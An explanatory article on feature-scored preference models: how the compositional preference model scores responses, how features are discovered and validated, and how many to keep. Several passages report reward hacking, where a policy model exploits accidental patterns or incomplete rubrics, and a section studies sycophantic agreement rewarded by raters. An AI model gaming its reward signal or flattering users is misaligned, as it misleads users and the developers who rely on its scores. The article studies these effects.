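# Choosing and validating the feature list for language-model-scored preference models

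## What is a feature-scored preference model, and what does its feature list decide?

A preference model, more commonly called a reward model, is a statistical model that gives a language model's response a numerical score, intended to be higher for responses people prefer. Developers use the scores mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a language model to write responses that score highly, and for best-of-n sampling, where they draw n responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

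Most preference models compute a response's score in a single step inside a large neural network, so nobody can read off why one response scored higher than another. For a feature-scored preference model, people write a short list of features, which are named properties of a response such as factuality or level of detail. A language model (the scorer) rates each response on each feature. A small linear model (the combiner), fitted to human comparisons, then weights the ratings and adds them up. A property of a response can therefore affect the final score only through the ratings on the listed features.

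### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a set of pairwise comparisons. A person reads a prompt x and two responses, y1 and y2, and marks the better one. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score R and makes the probability of preferring y1 depend on the gap between the two scores:

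p(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(R1 − R2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty for one comparison as log(1 + e^(score of the rejected response − score of the chosen one)). The penalty is 0.69 if the model scores both responses the same, 0.05 if the chosen one leads by 3, and 3.05 if it trails by 3. It is debatable whether the scores measure anything beyond an ordering. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) suggests that there may be no true numerical score to recover if comparisons are the only access to people's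 preferences.

A standard preference model computes R using a pretrained language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Developers fine-tune the whole network on the comparisons. Because the network has billions of adjustable parameters, it can fit many patterns in the data, including accidental ones, and a language model trained heavily to maximize R will learn to exploit them.

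### The compositional preference model, step by step

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) proposed the feature-scored alternative and called it the compositional preference model (CPM). They used two scorers, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's much smaller Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters). Both are now outdated, so the figures below describe scorers of that generation. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, a collection of Reddit posts with replies.

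A feature description contains what to judge, what a score of 1 means and what a score of 10 means. A template turns the description into a scoring prompt. The factuality prompt for HH-RLHF begins with instructions to read a conversation between a human and an AI assistant and rate the factual correctness of the assistant's reply from 1 (egregiously incorrect) to 10 (fully correct). The conversation follows, and then an instruction to answer with only a number. Each of the 13 features has its own prompt, so scoring one response takes 13 requests and comparing two takes 26.

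Go and colleagues then standardise each feature's scores by subtracting the average score in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. A response with a standardised score of 0 is average on that feature, and a response with a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. This makes scores comparable across features with different spreads.

Every response now has a vector r, with one standardised score per feature. The combiner works on the difference between the two vectors in a comparison. It is a logistic regression, which fits one weight per feature so as to predict which response the person chose:

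p = σ(λ·(r1 − r2))

Here λ is the vector of weights, and the dot means multiplying each score difference by its weight and adding the results. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with R replaced by the weighted sum λ·r. The same sum can score a single response, as best-of-n sampling requires. Go and colleagues also penalized large weights. They chose the penalty's type and strength by cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the training data and checking on the remaining fifth, five times.

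The list has 13 features. A fourteenth input, the length of the response in tokens, is a plain count that needs no scorer.

| Feature | What the scorer judges about the reply | 1 means | 10 means | Weight, GPT-3.5 | Weight, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | helps the person who asked | not helpful | very helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| enough-detail | has enough detail to help | too little | very detailed | 0.235 | 0.244 |
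| factuality | is factually correct | egregiously incorrect | fully correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| readability | is easy to read, not too technical | very difficult | very easy | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| specificity | is specific enough | too vague | very specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| biased | is biased or one-sided | very biased | not biased at all | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| relevance | bears on the question | off-topic | very relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
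| easy-to-understand | is easy to understand | very difficult | very easy | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| fail-to-consider-context | ignores the asker's context | ignores it | takes it into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| too-long | is too long | too long | not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| repetitive | is repetitive | very repetitive | not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| intent | grasps the asker's intent | fails to | perfectly | −0.008 | 0.024 |
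| fail-to-consider-individual-preferences | ignores cultural or individual preferences | ignores them | takes them into account | −0.056 | −0.042 |
| response length | (token count) | | | 0.101 | 0.075 |

The weights were fitted on HH-RLHF. The good end of every scale is 10, so a high score on "biased" means the reply is unbiased. The enough-detail feature is described as sufficiency, but its top anchor is "very detailed", so a scorer that takes the anchor literally will reward more detail than is useful. The people who made these comparisons were judging helpfulness, so the helpfulness feature comes close to asking the scorer for the final answer rather than for one component of it. Go and colleagues also tried shorter lists, reworded descriptions and training sets as small as 100 comparisons.

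### A worked example

In one example from Go and colleagues, the question is what one can create with Java programming. One answer explains that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer. The other is the single word "Robots". The standardised scores below come from GPT-3.5.

| Feature | Java explanation | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
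| helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.000 |
| enough-detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| fail-to-consider-context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The products sum to about 0.93, and σ(0.93) is about 0.72. From these five features alone, the CPM predicts a 72% chance that a person prefers the explanation.

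That figure leaves out the other nine inputs, because Go and colleagues do not report the scores on them. The weights on those nine sum to 0.515 in absolute value, compared with 0.895 for the five in the table, so they could matter. If the two answers differed by one standard deviation on each of the nine, and every difference favored the same answer, the probability would move to 0.60 or 0.81, depending on which one.

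The original ratings can be recovered from the standardised scores here. The published factuality scores all differ by multiples of about 0.28, and the lowest and highest are nine steps apart, as whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 would be. If that is the scale, the explanation got a 10 for factuality and "Robots" got a 2, while the average training response got about 4. The same reasoning gives steps of about 0.49 for enough-detail. Multiplying each step by its feature's weight shows that one extra point for detail raises the total by 0.116, and one extra point for factuality raises it by 0.053. A point of detail therefore counts about twice as much as a point of factuality in this CPM, which is hard to guess from their weights of 0.235 and 0.187.

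### What fitting can repair and what it cannot

Fitting adjusts only fourteen numbers, but it can still compensate for many flaws in the feature list. A feature that people do not care about gets a weight near zero, and a feature whose scale runs backwards gets a negative weight and predicts just as well. The sign correction is useful for features with names like "biased", since a scorer could easily take 10 to mean "yes, biased". The regression would correct for this if the scorer did it every time, but if it did so half the time, the scores would be close to noise.

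A negative weight need not indicate a reversed scale, though. Readability has a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5, but people's preference for readable answers probably doesn't depend on which model scores the features. Each weight reflects what a feature adds to the others in the sum, which here include easy-to-understand, a feature very similar to readability.

Fitting the weights cannot make up for a feature missing from the list. Suppose people like polite answers, but the list has no feature for politeness. If two responses differ only in politeness and get identical scores on every listed feature, then r1 − r2 is zero, λ·0 is zero, and the predicted probability is 0.5 for any weights. More often, the missing feature is probably correlated with a listed one. If polite answers also tend to be longer, the weight on length will absorb some of the effect of politeness,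 and the model will then score long, rude answers too highly.

Fitting also cannot correct a badly scored feature, because the combiner receives only the scores. In another of the printed examples, a question about the history of the Mona Lisa, one answer attributes the painting to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave this answer a standardised factuality score of 0.278, which is above the average for training responses and equals 5 out of 10 on the grid worked out above. If a scorer is often wrong about facts, the regression will shrink the weight on factuality, which limits the damage but also reduces the influence of the scores it got right.

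The same two weaknesses appear in work on rubrics, the sets of criteria that many newer systems use instead of a list. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that language models in training can exploit incomplete rubrics and imperfect verdicts, so a higher rubric score does not necessarily mean a better response.

The combiner is also limited because it applies the same weights to every prompt. People may want more detail in an answer to a tax question than in a reply to a greeting, and a fixed λ cannot express that. The scorer can partly adjust for this because it reads the prompt as well as the response. With a feature description like "enough detail to be helpful", the scorer judges how much detail is enough for each prompt.

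### Two yardsticks: preference accuracy and best-of-n win rate

Two measures are commonly used to compare feature lists. One is preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (ones not used to fit the model) in which the model gives the higher score to the response the person preferred. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The best-of-n win rate comes from a different experiment. The preference model scores n fresh responses to one prompt. A judge then compares the top-scoring response with one drawn at random from the same n, and the win rate is how often the judge prefers the top-scoring one. Guessing gets 50% here too. Go and colleagues relied on this measure, with n = 16, responses from Flan-T5, and Anthropic's Claude 2 standing in for human judges:

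| Preference model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| CPM with GPT-3.5 as scorer (one run) | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| CPM with Flan-T5 as scorer | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard preference model on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fair comparison is between the two models that use Flan-T5. On HH-RLHF, the CPM is well ahead. On SHP, the gap is 1.6 points and each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the result doesn't show which model is better. Training data also matters, since a separate preference model fine-tuned on a much larger collection reached 82.9% on HH-RLHF, matching the best CPM.

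The judge's instructions are another reason for caution. Claude 2 had to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and all four have a close counterpart on the CPM's feature list. This overlap favors the CPM and may explain some of its lead.

Accuracy and win rate can diverge for several reasons. One is that accuracy counts every pair equally, while selection depends only on which response ranks first. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts for which exactly one of four responses fitted the request. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, while the highest share of prompts on which a model ranked the right response first was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. The second figure is a best-of-n accuracy, which requires a known right answer, rather than a win rate, which requires only a judge. These results suggest that a model that ranks about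 70% of pairs correctly may still fail to pick the best of four responses about half the time.

Easy cases can also inflate an overall correlation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across the whole set, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the top-rated response achieved just 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have. Much of the problem was ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and two thirds of the pairs received equal ratings. A feature scored from 1 to 10 is coarser still, as the readability tie in the Java example shows. Summing fourteen inputs will break most ties, but a tie broken by the token count is decided by length rather than quality.

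Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses also often means selecting one that the preference model has scored too high. Go and colleagues tested for this by treating an existing preference model as the source of true preferences and fitting new models to its choices. They then used the fitted models to select the best response from larger and larger sets, and checked whether the "true" score rose with the fitted one. On SHP, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.981 for the CPM with GPT-3.5, 0.928 for the CPM with Flan-T5, and 0.057 for the standard model. For selecting responses, this is a stronger argument for the CPM than the win rates are.

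How well accuracy predicts best-of-n results seems to depend on whose preferences are being modeled. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on their benchmark and performance in best-of-16 selection on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Most of their benchmark measures accuracy by having the model pick one response out of four, which is closer to best-of-n selection than ordinary pairwise accuracy is. For preferences that differ from person to person, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.26 between benchmark results and best-of-n results. RLHF results are even harder to predict. In 17 training runs by Malik and colleagues, benchmark accuracy was only a rough guide, and reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results.

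### Fixed lists and per-prompt rubrics

The CPM applies the same fixed list of features to every prompt and response. A rubric is a set of criteria for checking a response, often with yes-or-no answers and often written for a single prompt. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a typical case, a language model breaks one user's prompt down into criteria, a judge answers yes, partly or no to each, and a weighted sum of the answers gives the reward. The word "rubric" can also mean a fixed list. *ActReview* (2026), on generating peer reviews, compares a fixed rubric shared by all instances of a task with rubrics that adapt to the weakness under discussion in each paper.

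A fixed feature gets a score in every comparison in the training set, so its weight can be estimated from thousands of human choices. A criterion written for one prompt may never occur again, so a person or a language model usually assigns its weight instead. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes adding up fixed points for satisfied criteria as a common approach. The paper instead uses a network that reads the text of a criterion and predicts how difficult it is and how well it separates good responses from bad.

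Per-prompt criteria can capture things a general list cannot, such as a required format or a forbidden word. *ARES* (2026) compared a general rubric, with criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, with question-specific rubrics as rewards for training. The question-specific rubrics did better on average, but the general one did better on WritingBench and on HealthBench, which tests medical answers. *PaTaRM* (2025) uses global criteria for every prompt and extra criteria specific to each one.

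Research has moved towards per-prompt lists, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its review of the field, but fixed lists are still used. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fixed list of four aspects for the preference data of an open multimodal model. Qwen3-235B, a far stronger scorer than any Go and colleagues had, scores each aspect in a separate request, and the final score is the unweighted average of the four. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is closer to the CPM. A language model scores options on named dimensions, and a ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) turns those scores into a model of preference.

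Much of the recent evidence on choosing criteria therefore comes from rubrics, and it only partly applies to a fixed feature list. A judge using a rubric might check whether a reply mentions a particular drug interaction, which takes little interpretation, while a scorer rating a fixed feature such as "readability" must decide what it means for each prompt.

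## Where do candidate features come from?

Fitting cannot make up for a feature that nobody proposed, so it makes sense to start with more candidates than the final list will hold. People can write candidates themselves, or ask a language model to propose some after reading a sample of responses. They can also show the model pairs of responses, tell it which one in each pair was preferred, and ask it to explain why. Researchers can also search the numbers inside a model for patterns that predict preferences and give each pattern a name.

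These methods differ mainly in how they use the preference labels, the records of which response people chose. A list built with the labels is more likely to contain features that matter to people, but it is harder to test fairly.

### Lists that people write

Go and colleagues chose their 13 features in advance. They give general guidance on choosing features, saying the list should be diverse enough to cover the broad idea of preference but not overlap so much that the model becomes inefficient or hard to interpret.

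They also see an advantage in having people choose the features, because a CPM can then learn weights only for properties that somebody thought worth measuring, so a language model trained against it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

People who write down what makes a response good probably list virtues, but raters also choose responses for reasons few people would list, and their comparisons record those choices too. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated one such reason in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They examined whether human comparisons reward sycophancy, in particular responses that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

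Their list is only partly human-written. Claude 2 brainstormed features, and the researchers merged those with similar meanings, leaving 24. Some are the usual virtues, such as being truthful, relevant and logically sound. Go and colleagues' list has no counterpart for others, such as agreement with the user's stated beliefs, agreement with the user's implied beliefs, assertiveness, empathy, humor and optimism.

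The scoring differed from the CPM's as well. GPT-4 read both responses in a comparison and answered one question per feature, such as which response was more polite, with the option of calling them similar. Each answer became +1, −1 or 0. Sharma and colleagues collected these answers for 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and fitted

p(A preferred to B) = σ(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + …)

where φ is the answer on a feature and α is its weight. This is the CPM's formula with a direct comparison in place of a difference between two ratings. The fit was Bayesian, so it produced a range of plausible values for each weight, and it started from the assumption that most weights are close to zero. The main analysis reports 23 features, presumably because it combines the two about agreeing with the user, whose separate effects were hard to tell apart.

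On 1,000 held-out comparisons, the model predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A standard preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. The gap is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points for 1,000 comparisons. Sharma and colleagues also tuned one setting of the fit using held-out accuracy, which may have raised the model's accuracy, but only slightly because it was a single setting.

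No single feature moved the probability of being preferred more than about 6 points from 50%, a shift that corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. A response that is ahead on five such features and tied on the rest has a predicted probability of σ(1.2), or 77%, of being preferred. The model's accuracy must therefore come from adding up many modest effects, so a candidate feature can be worth including even if it doesn't look important by itself.

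Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and in some reruns assertiveness was even more predictive. Go and colleagues used the same dataset, but their list includes neither feature. Any effect of agreement that their CPM captured must have come through another feature, perhaps helpfulness, if the scorer rated answers that agreed with the user as more helpful.

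It is probably better to include agreement with the user in the list, even if the preference model shouldn't reward flattery, because a developer can set the feature's fitted weight to zero before using the model. If the feature is missing, correlated features absorb its effect, and nobody can remove it.

Agreement also shows that a listed feature can be too coarse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the finding with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid, using Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and a dataset called Community Alignment. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. "Agrees with the user" therefore combines agreeing with a sound claim and agreeing with a mistaken one, which a developer would want to treat differently. If these were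 separate features, each could have its own weight in the fit.

### Lists that a language model proposes without seeing preferences

Go and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that language models could discover features in addition to scoring them. Three of the same researchers later tried this in *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025). *FaST* fitted a separate feature-scored model for each user, based on that user's answers to a questionnaire with fewer than 100 questions. The paper's two new datasets are DnD, which has 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game with three possible actions each, and ELIP, which has 100 open-ended questions with four possible answers each.

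The discovery step is a single request to GPT-4o. The prompt contains the questions, all the possible responses, and an instruction to propose 20 features that are unique, diverse and applicable across the whole set. For each feature, GPT-4o returns a short name, a question for the scorer, and a phrase for each end of a scale from 1 to 5. For example, the feature "humorous_tone" comes with the question "How much humor or playfulness is present in the explanation?" and a scale from completely serious and formal to highly humorous or playful. These phrases go straight into the scoring prompt, so nobody has to write any part of the feature description.

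GPT-4o's prompt did not include which response any user chose. All users share one feature list, and only the weights differ. In the experiments, the prompt included only the training half of each questionnaire, although Thonet and colleagues describe the method as using the entire questionnaire. That half was 64 situations for DnD and 50 questions for ELIP, with about 200 short responses in each case. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, a developer would have to choose a sample, and the model could easily miss a property that is rare in that sample.

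The ELIP list shows the strengths and weaknesses of this method. The table gives 10 of its 20 features, with the weights fitted for a simulated user who prefers child-friendly, concise and humorous answers.

| Feature | What the scorer judges about the answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| humorous_tone | has humor or playfulness | 0.406 |
| visual_imagery | evokes visual images | 0.403 |
| emotional_engagement | tries to engage the reader emotionally | 0.320 |
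| metaphorical_analogy | uses metaphors or analogies | 0.308 |
| precision | is precise and detailed | −0.269 |
| technical_jargon | uses technical terms | −0.155 |
| biological_focus | focuses on biological aspects | −0.075 |
| mechanical_focus | focuses on mechanical or physical systems | −0.021 |
| evolutionary_perspective | takes an evolutionary perspective | 0.013 |
| abstractness | is abstract or theoretical | −0.002 |

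The large weights fit the user well, but features like biological_focus are a problem because they mostly describe the question. Four answers to "What is civil engineering?" will usually get about the same score for biological focus, so the feature cancels out of the comparison whatever its weight. GPT-4o proposed several such features even though the prompt asked for features that weren't specific to a subset of the data.

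The list has no feature for conciseness, even though a preference for concise or detailed answers is one of the three dimensions that define the simulated users. Thonet and colleagues had also asked GPT-4o to vary verbosity when it wrote the answers. The precision feature seems to partly substitute for the missing one, since its weight is negative. A person reading the list could have quickly noticed the gap.

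ELIP is also an easy test for this method. GPT-4o wrote the answers, proposed the features and simulated the users' choices, so the differences in the data are ones that GPT-4o already produces and recognizes. Real people may care about differences that it wouldn't propose as features.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) also tries to find features without labels, selecting them by how well they help to reconstruct the texts in a dataset. It then uses 50 features in each of two CPMs, one for HH-RLHF and one for SHP. Its HH-RLHF results can be compared with the two lists described above, since all three models were fitted to comparisons from that dataset.

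| | Source of the features | Number | Among the strongest predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | People | 13, plus length | Helpfulness, enough detail, factuality |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 2, edited by people | 24 | Agreement with the user's beliefs, assertiveness |
| *Dataset Featurization* | Automated, without labels | 50 | Educational content, clear and distinct sections, implying a misunderstanding (negative) |

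The table can't be used to rank the lists, because the scorers, samples and fitting methods differ too. It does show that the choice of list changes the account of what people want. The automated list includes a feature for clear sections, which closely matches "structured" in Sharma and colleagues' list but nothing among Go and colleagues' 13 features. It also includes "focuses on human behavior and nationality", with a weight of −0.122. Raters probably don't dislike human behavior as a topic, so the feature may stand in for something else, such as answers to provocative questions. Checking this would require reading the high-scoring responses.

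### Explanations of known preferences

A language model that sees only responses has to guess which differences matter. To reduce the guesswork, the developer shows it a prompt and two responses, states which one people preferred, and asks why. After many comparisons, the developer groups similar reasons, and each group becomes a candidate feature.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses this approach with GPT-4o and finds 21 categories of preference. Because both responses answer the same prompt, a reason for choosing one must be about a difference between them, so the approach should produce fewer features like biological_focus.

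A language model asked why one response was preferred to another can give a plausible explanation for almost any outcome. If one response is longer and clearer while the other is shorter and more accurate, the model can cite whichever advantage the winner has. It may also favor reasons that sound respectable. For example, GPT-4o seems more likely to attribute a choice to clarity than to flattery, even when flattery decided it.

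The same paper compares GPT-4o's reasons with those picked by people and by other language models, including Gemini and Claude 3.7. In the human study, each participant saw 20 questions with two answers each. Participants read in the instructions that most people prefer Response 1, then selected all the reasons they thought applied, with "other" as an option. The study is a useful check on whether the reasons make sense to people, but it can't show that the reasons caused the original choices, because the participants also knew the outcome before explaining it.

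A better test is to have the scorer rate new pairs of responses on the proposed features without being shown which response won, then check how well the combiner predicts the winner from those ratings. Developers could also run a control in which they give the language model the wrong winner for some pairs. If its explanations of the false outcomes are just as fluent and produce much the same features, the explanations carry little information about what people prefer.

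### Features mined from model representations

All the methods so far depend on a person or a language model thinking of a feature. Mining instead finds a pattern first and describes it afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a model's internal numbers in terms of a large set of simpler patterns, only a few of which are active for any one text.

Suppose a model represents a response as a vector x, which may have thousands of entries. In a common version, the autoencoder computes

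z = max(0, Wx + b), and then reconstructs x as approximately Dz

Training adjusts W, b and D so that the reconstruction is accurate while most entries of z are zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. If a latent is active mainly on texts with bulleted lists, it probably represents something like "uses bulleted lists". Nobody specifies in advance what the latents should represent.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies this to embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a text. It trains the autoencoder on the embeddings of responses without using preference labels, then uses the labels to select the latents that predict which response people preferred. The output is a set of short descriptions such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". Across six widely used preference datasets, five to ten such concepts account for much of the preference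 signal.

Mining can turn up properties that a list of virtues would omit. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), one of 18 mined features is whether a response directly fulfills a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it. With length and the other features held constant, this feature's predicted effect on win rate was about four percentage points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses than when people did. Developers who save money by having a language model label the comparisons may therefore end up with a list that describes the model's preferences.

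### Does the name fit what was found?

The main difficulty with mined features is naming them. A person or a language model looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and guesses what they have in common. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains an autoencoder on the internal numbers of a reward model and names one latent "Guidance and support", with a caveat that a few examples deviate from the theme. Two of the printed examples, "Let's talk about it when you have some time. Take care!" and an offer to help with anything else or just chat, read like the friendly end of a conversation. Another, about narrative techniques in a well-crafted story, fits neither description very well.

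A poor name for a latent matters more for a feature-scored preference model than for a study of the reward model itself. The reward model uses the latent directly, so the name doesn't affect its scores. A prompted scorer gets only the words "guidance and support", and will presumably give a high score to a page of careful advice whether or not the latent is active on it. The name may therefore not predict preferences as well as the latent does. Testing this requires scoring responses using the name alone and refitting the weights.

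Even an accurately named feature may be hard to connect with the preference it is supposed to explain. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the latents that best separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Only four of the top ten have names directly related to judging correctness. The ten include the expected "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also "Concluding or summarizing statements". Perhaps true and false answers on TruthfulQA tend to end differently. If so, the latent for concluding statements is useful on this dataset but would be a poor thing to reward elsewhere.

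Features that start out as words have a milder version of the problem, because the scorer may not measure what the words mean. Grog, a simulated user in the DnD dataset, is a half-orc barbarian who acts on impulse. His weights are mostly what one would expect: 0.26 for direct action, −0.18 for caution and −0.21 for self-preservation. But his largest weight, 0.35, is for risk_assessment, which is defined as how much a choice involves evaluating or mitigating danger.

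One possible explanation is that the scorer, a small language model, rated how risky each action was. Another is that the weight can only be interpreted alongside the negative weight on caution, since the two features overlap. The weights alone can't show which explanation is right, but reading the scores for a dozen actions probably would. This check seems worth doing for every feature whose weight has an unexpected sign.

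### Which lists need fresh comparisons for testing?

Choosing features by how well they predict the labels can favour useless features that match the labels by luck. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate features, each no better than a coin flip. On 1,000 labelled comparisons, a typical one will agree with people about 50% of the time, give or take 1.6 points, but the best will agree about 55% of the time. If the features are independent, combining the ten best gives around 60% accuracy on those comparisons and 50% on new ones.

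Sparse autoencoders often have thousands of latents, so feature lists mined from them can fit accidents of the sample. The remedy is to set aside some comparisons before searching for features, and to use them neither for selecting latents nor for fitting weights. Lists built from explanations need the same precaution, because if GPT-4o has seen which response won, its reasons can also fit accidents of the sample, even without a regression.

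A feature list proposed without labels can't overfit to them. The comparisons whose texts GPT-4o read can therefore still be used to fit the weights, and a held-out set is needed only to check the fit. Thonet and colleagues relied partly on this. They used five random splits of each dataset but took their main feature list from the training half of one split, so on average about half of the test questions in the other four would have been among those GPT-4o had read. The leak is small because GPT-4o didn't see the users' choices, though a stricter test would have used entirely new questions.

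People can use preference labels without noticing, even when they write the feature list by hand. Go and colleagues, for example, included response length because they found it helpful on SHP. Someone who tries a list, checks its accuracy, rewrites two features and tries again is also selecting features by their fit to the labels. After a few rounds, the comparisons used to check each version are no longer a fair test of the final one.

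### Does a list carry over to other data?

Go and colleagues used the same 13 features for conversations with an assistant and for Reddit posts, changing only the sentence in the scoring prompt that introduces the text. The list can be reused because features like factuality and relevance are general, but the weights still have to be refitted for each dataset.

The features that GPT-4o proposed for DnD include magical_investigation and mystical_awareness, which are useless outside fantasy games. The same discovery prompt produced an entirely different list for ELIP. So each new dataset needs its own list, but the same procedure can produce it with one request. Within a single dataset, the results look fairly stable. When Thonet and colleagues generated a new list from a different half of the data, the features differed little, and test accuracy was between 0.2 and 2.7 points lower.

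Lists from larger datasets can be just as specific to their source. In *Dataset Featurization*, the strongest feature is educational content for HH-RLHF and "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" for SHP. Surprising responses may well get votes on Reddit, but a developer building a tax assistant has no reason to want them.

A dataset that mixes topics can also hide differences between them. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* finds that its 21 preference categories occur at different rates in computer science and AI than in arts and humanities. A developer whose users ask mostly about one field should therefore draw the sample for feature discovery from that field, or at least check that the sample includes enough examples from it.

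## How many features should be kept, and which ones?

GPT-4o can propose 20 candidate features in one request, and a sparse autoencoder can supply thousands. Each feature kept adds two requests to every comparison and gives the regression more chances to fit chance patterns in the training data. But a short list may leave out something people care about.

### The CPM feature-count test

Go and colleagues tested shorter feature lists on HH-RLHF with Flan-T5 as the scorer. They ordered the 14 inputs by fitted weight, kept the first k, and measured the best-of-16 win rate. They put helpfulness first regardless of its weight, so that k = 1 would show how well a single overall rating works.

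| k | Inputs added | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helpfulness | 70.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 | fail-to-consider-context, enough-detail | 71.5% | 2.4 |
| 6 | factuality, response length, biased | 75.4% | 3.8 |
| 10 | easy-to-understand, specificity, too-long, intent | 73.5% | 3.7 |
| 14 | repetitive, fail-to-consider-individual-preferences, relevance, readability | 74.2% | 3.4 |

Six inputs have the highest win rate, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gap between one input and six is 4.7 points. If the runs are independent, its standard error is √(3.0² + 3.8²), or 4.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 4.7 points about a third of the time. Go and colleagues suggest that overlap between features might explain the lower win rate for 14 inputs, but that rate is only 1.2 points below the rate for six, with a standard error of 5.1, so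 the difference doesn't need an explanation.

The test doesn't show that one feature is enough, either. Using all 14 inputs beat using helpfulness alone by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 4.5, so the true gain could be ten points or nothing. Detecting a true gain of 3.5 points 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would take roughly 13 times as many trials. Go and colleagues give the number of trials as 5 in the text but 10 in the table's caption. The result for 14 inputs is the same as in their main experiment, which had 10 trials, so perhaps only the shorter lists had 5.

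Helpfulness alone beats the standard preference model's 58.8% by about 12 points, a difference of nearly three standard errors that is unlikely to be noise. That is about three quarters of the full CPM's lead, so most of the lead may come from prompting a language model for a rating rather than from splitting the rating into features. Go and colleagues suspect that their training set was too small for the standard model. The judge is also asked about helpfulness first, which favors this feature.

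A model with only one feature has nothing to fit, because any positive weight ranks the responses in the same order. Sixteen responses rated from 1 to 10 must include some ties. Part of any gain from adding features may therefore come from breaking ties among the top-rated responses.

The order in which Go and colleagues added the inputs is also questionable. They added readability last because its weight is negative (−0.120), although its absolute weight is the sixth largest of the 14. They added response length fifth, although its weight is only 0.075. The test therefore never used just the six inputs with the largest absolute weights.

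Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, ranked features by absolute weight instead. They had language models compare pairs of responses on 87 features, such as clarity and correctness, and fitted a logistic regression to each dataset's preference labels. They kept the top six features and refitted. They also gave the same six to the language model as a rubric and let it weigh them itself. On held-out data, the fitted weights were more accurate than the rubric for three of four judges, and only 0.07 points less accurate for the fourth.

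A list of six features can be useful if they are well chosen, and it requires far fewer requests. Cao and colleagues asked about every attribute in both orders of the two responses, which takes 174 requests per comparison for 87 attributes and 12 for six. But they chose the six separately for each judge and each dataset. Greater verbosity was associated with preferred responses in one dataset and with rejected ones in another, so a short list chosen on one dataset may be a poor choice for the next.

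### How L1 and L2 penalties treat features

Ranking features and cutting the list at some point is one way to shorten it. Another is to let the regression do it, by adding a penalty on the weights. The fit then minimizes one of these two sums:

L1: prediction error + c(|λ1| + |λ2| + …)

L2: prediction error + c(λ1² + λ2² + …)

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. Both penalties make the weights smaller, but only L1 sets some of them to exactly zero, which removes those features from the list.

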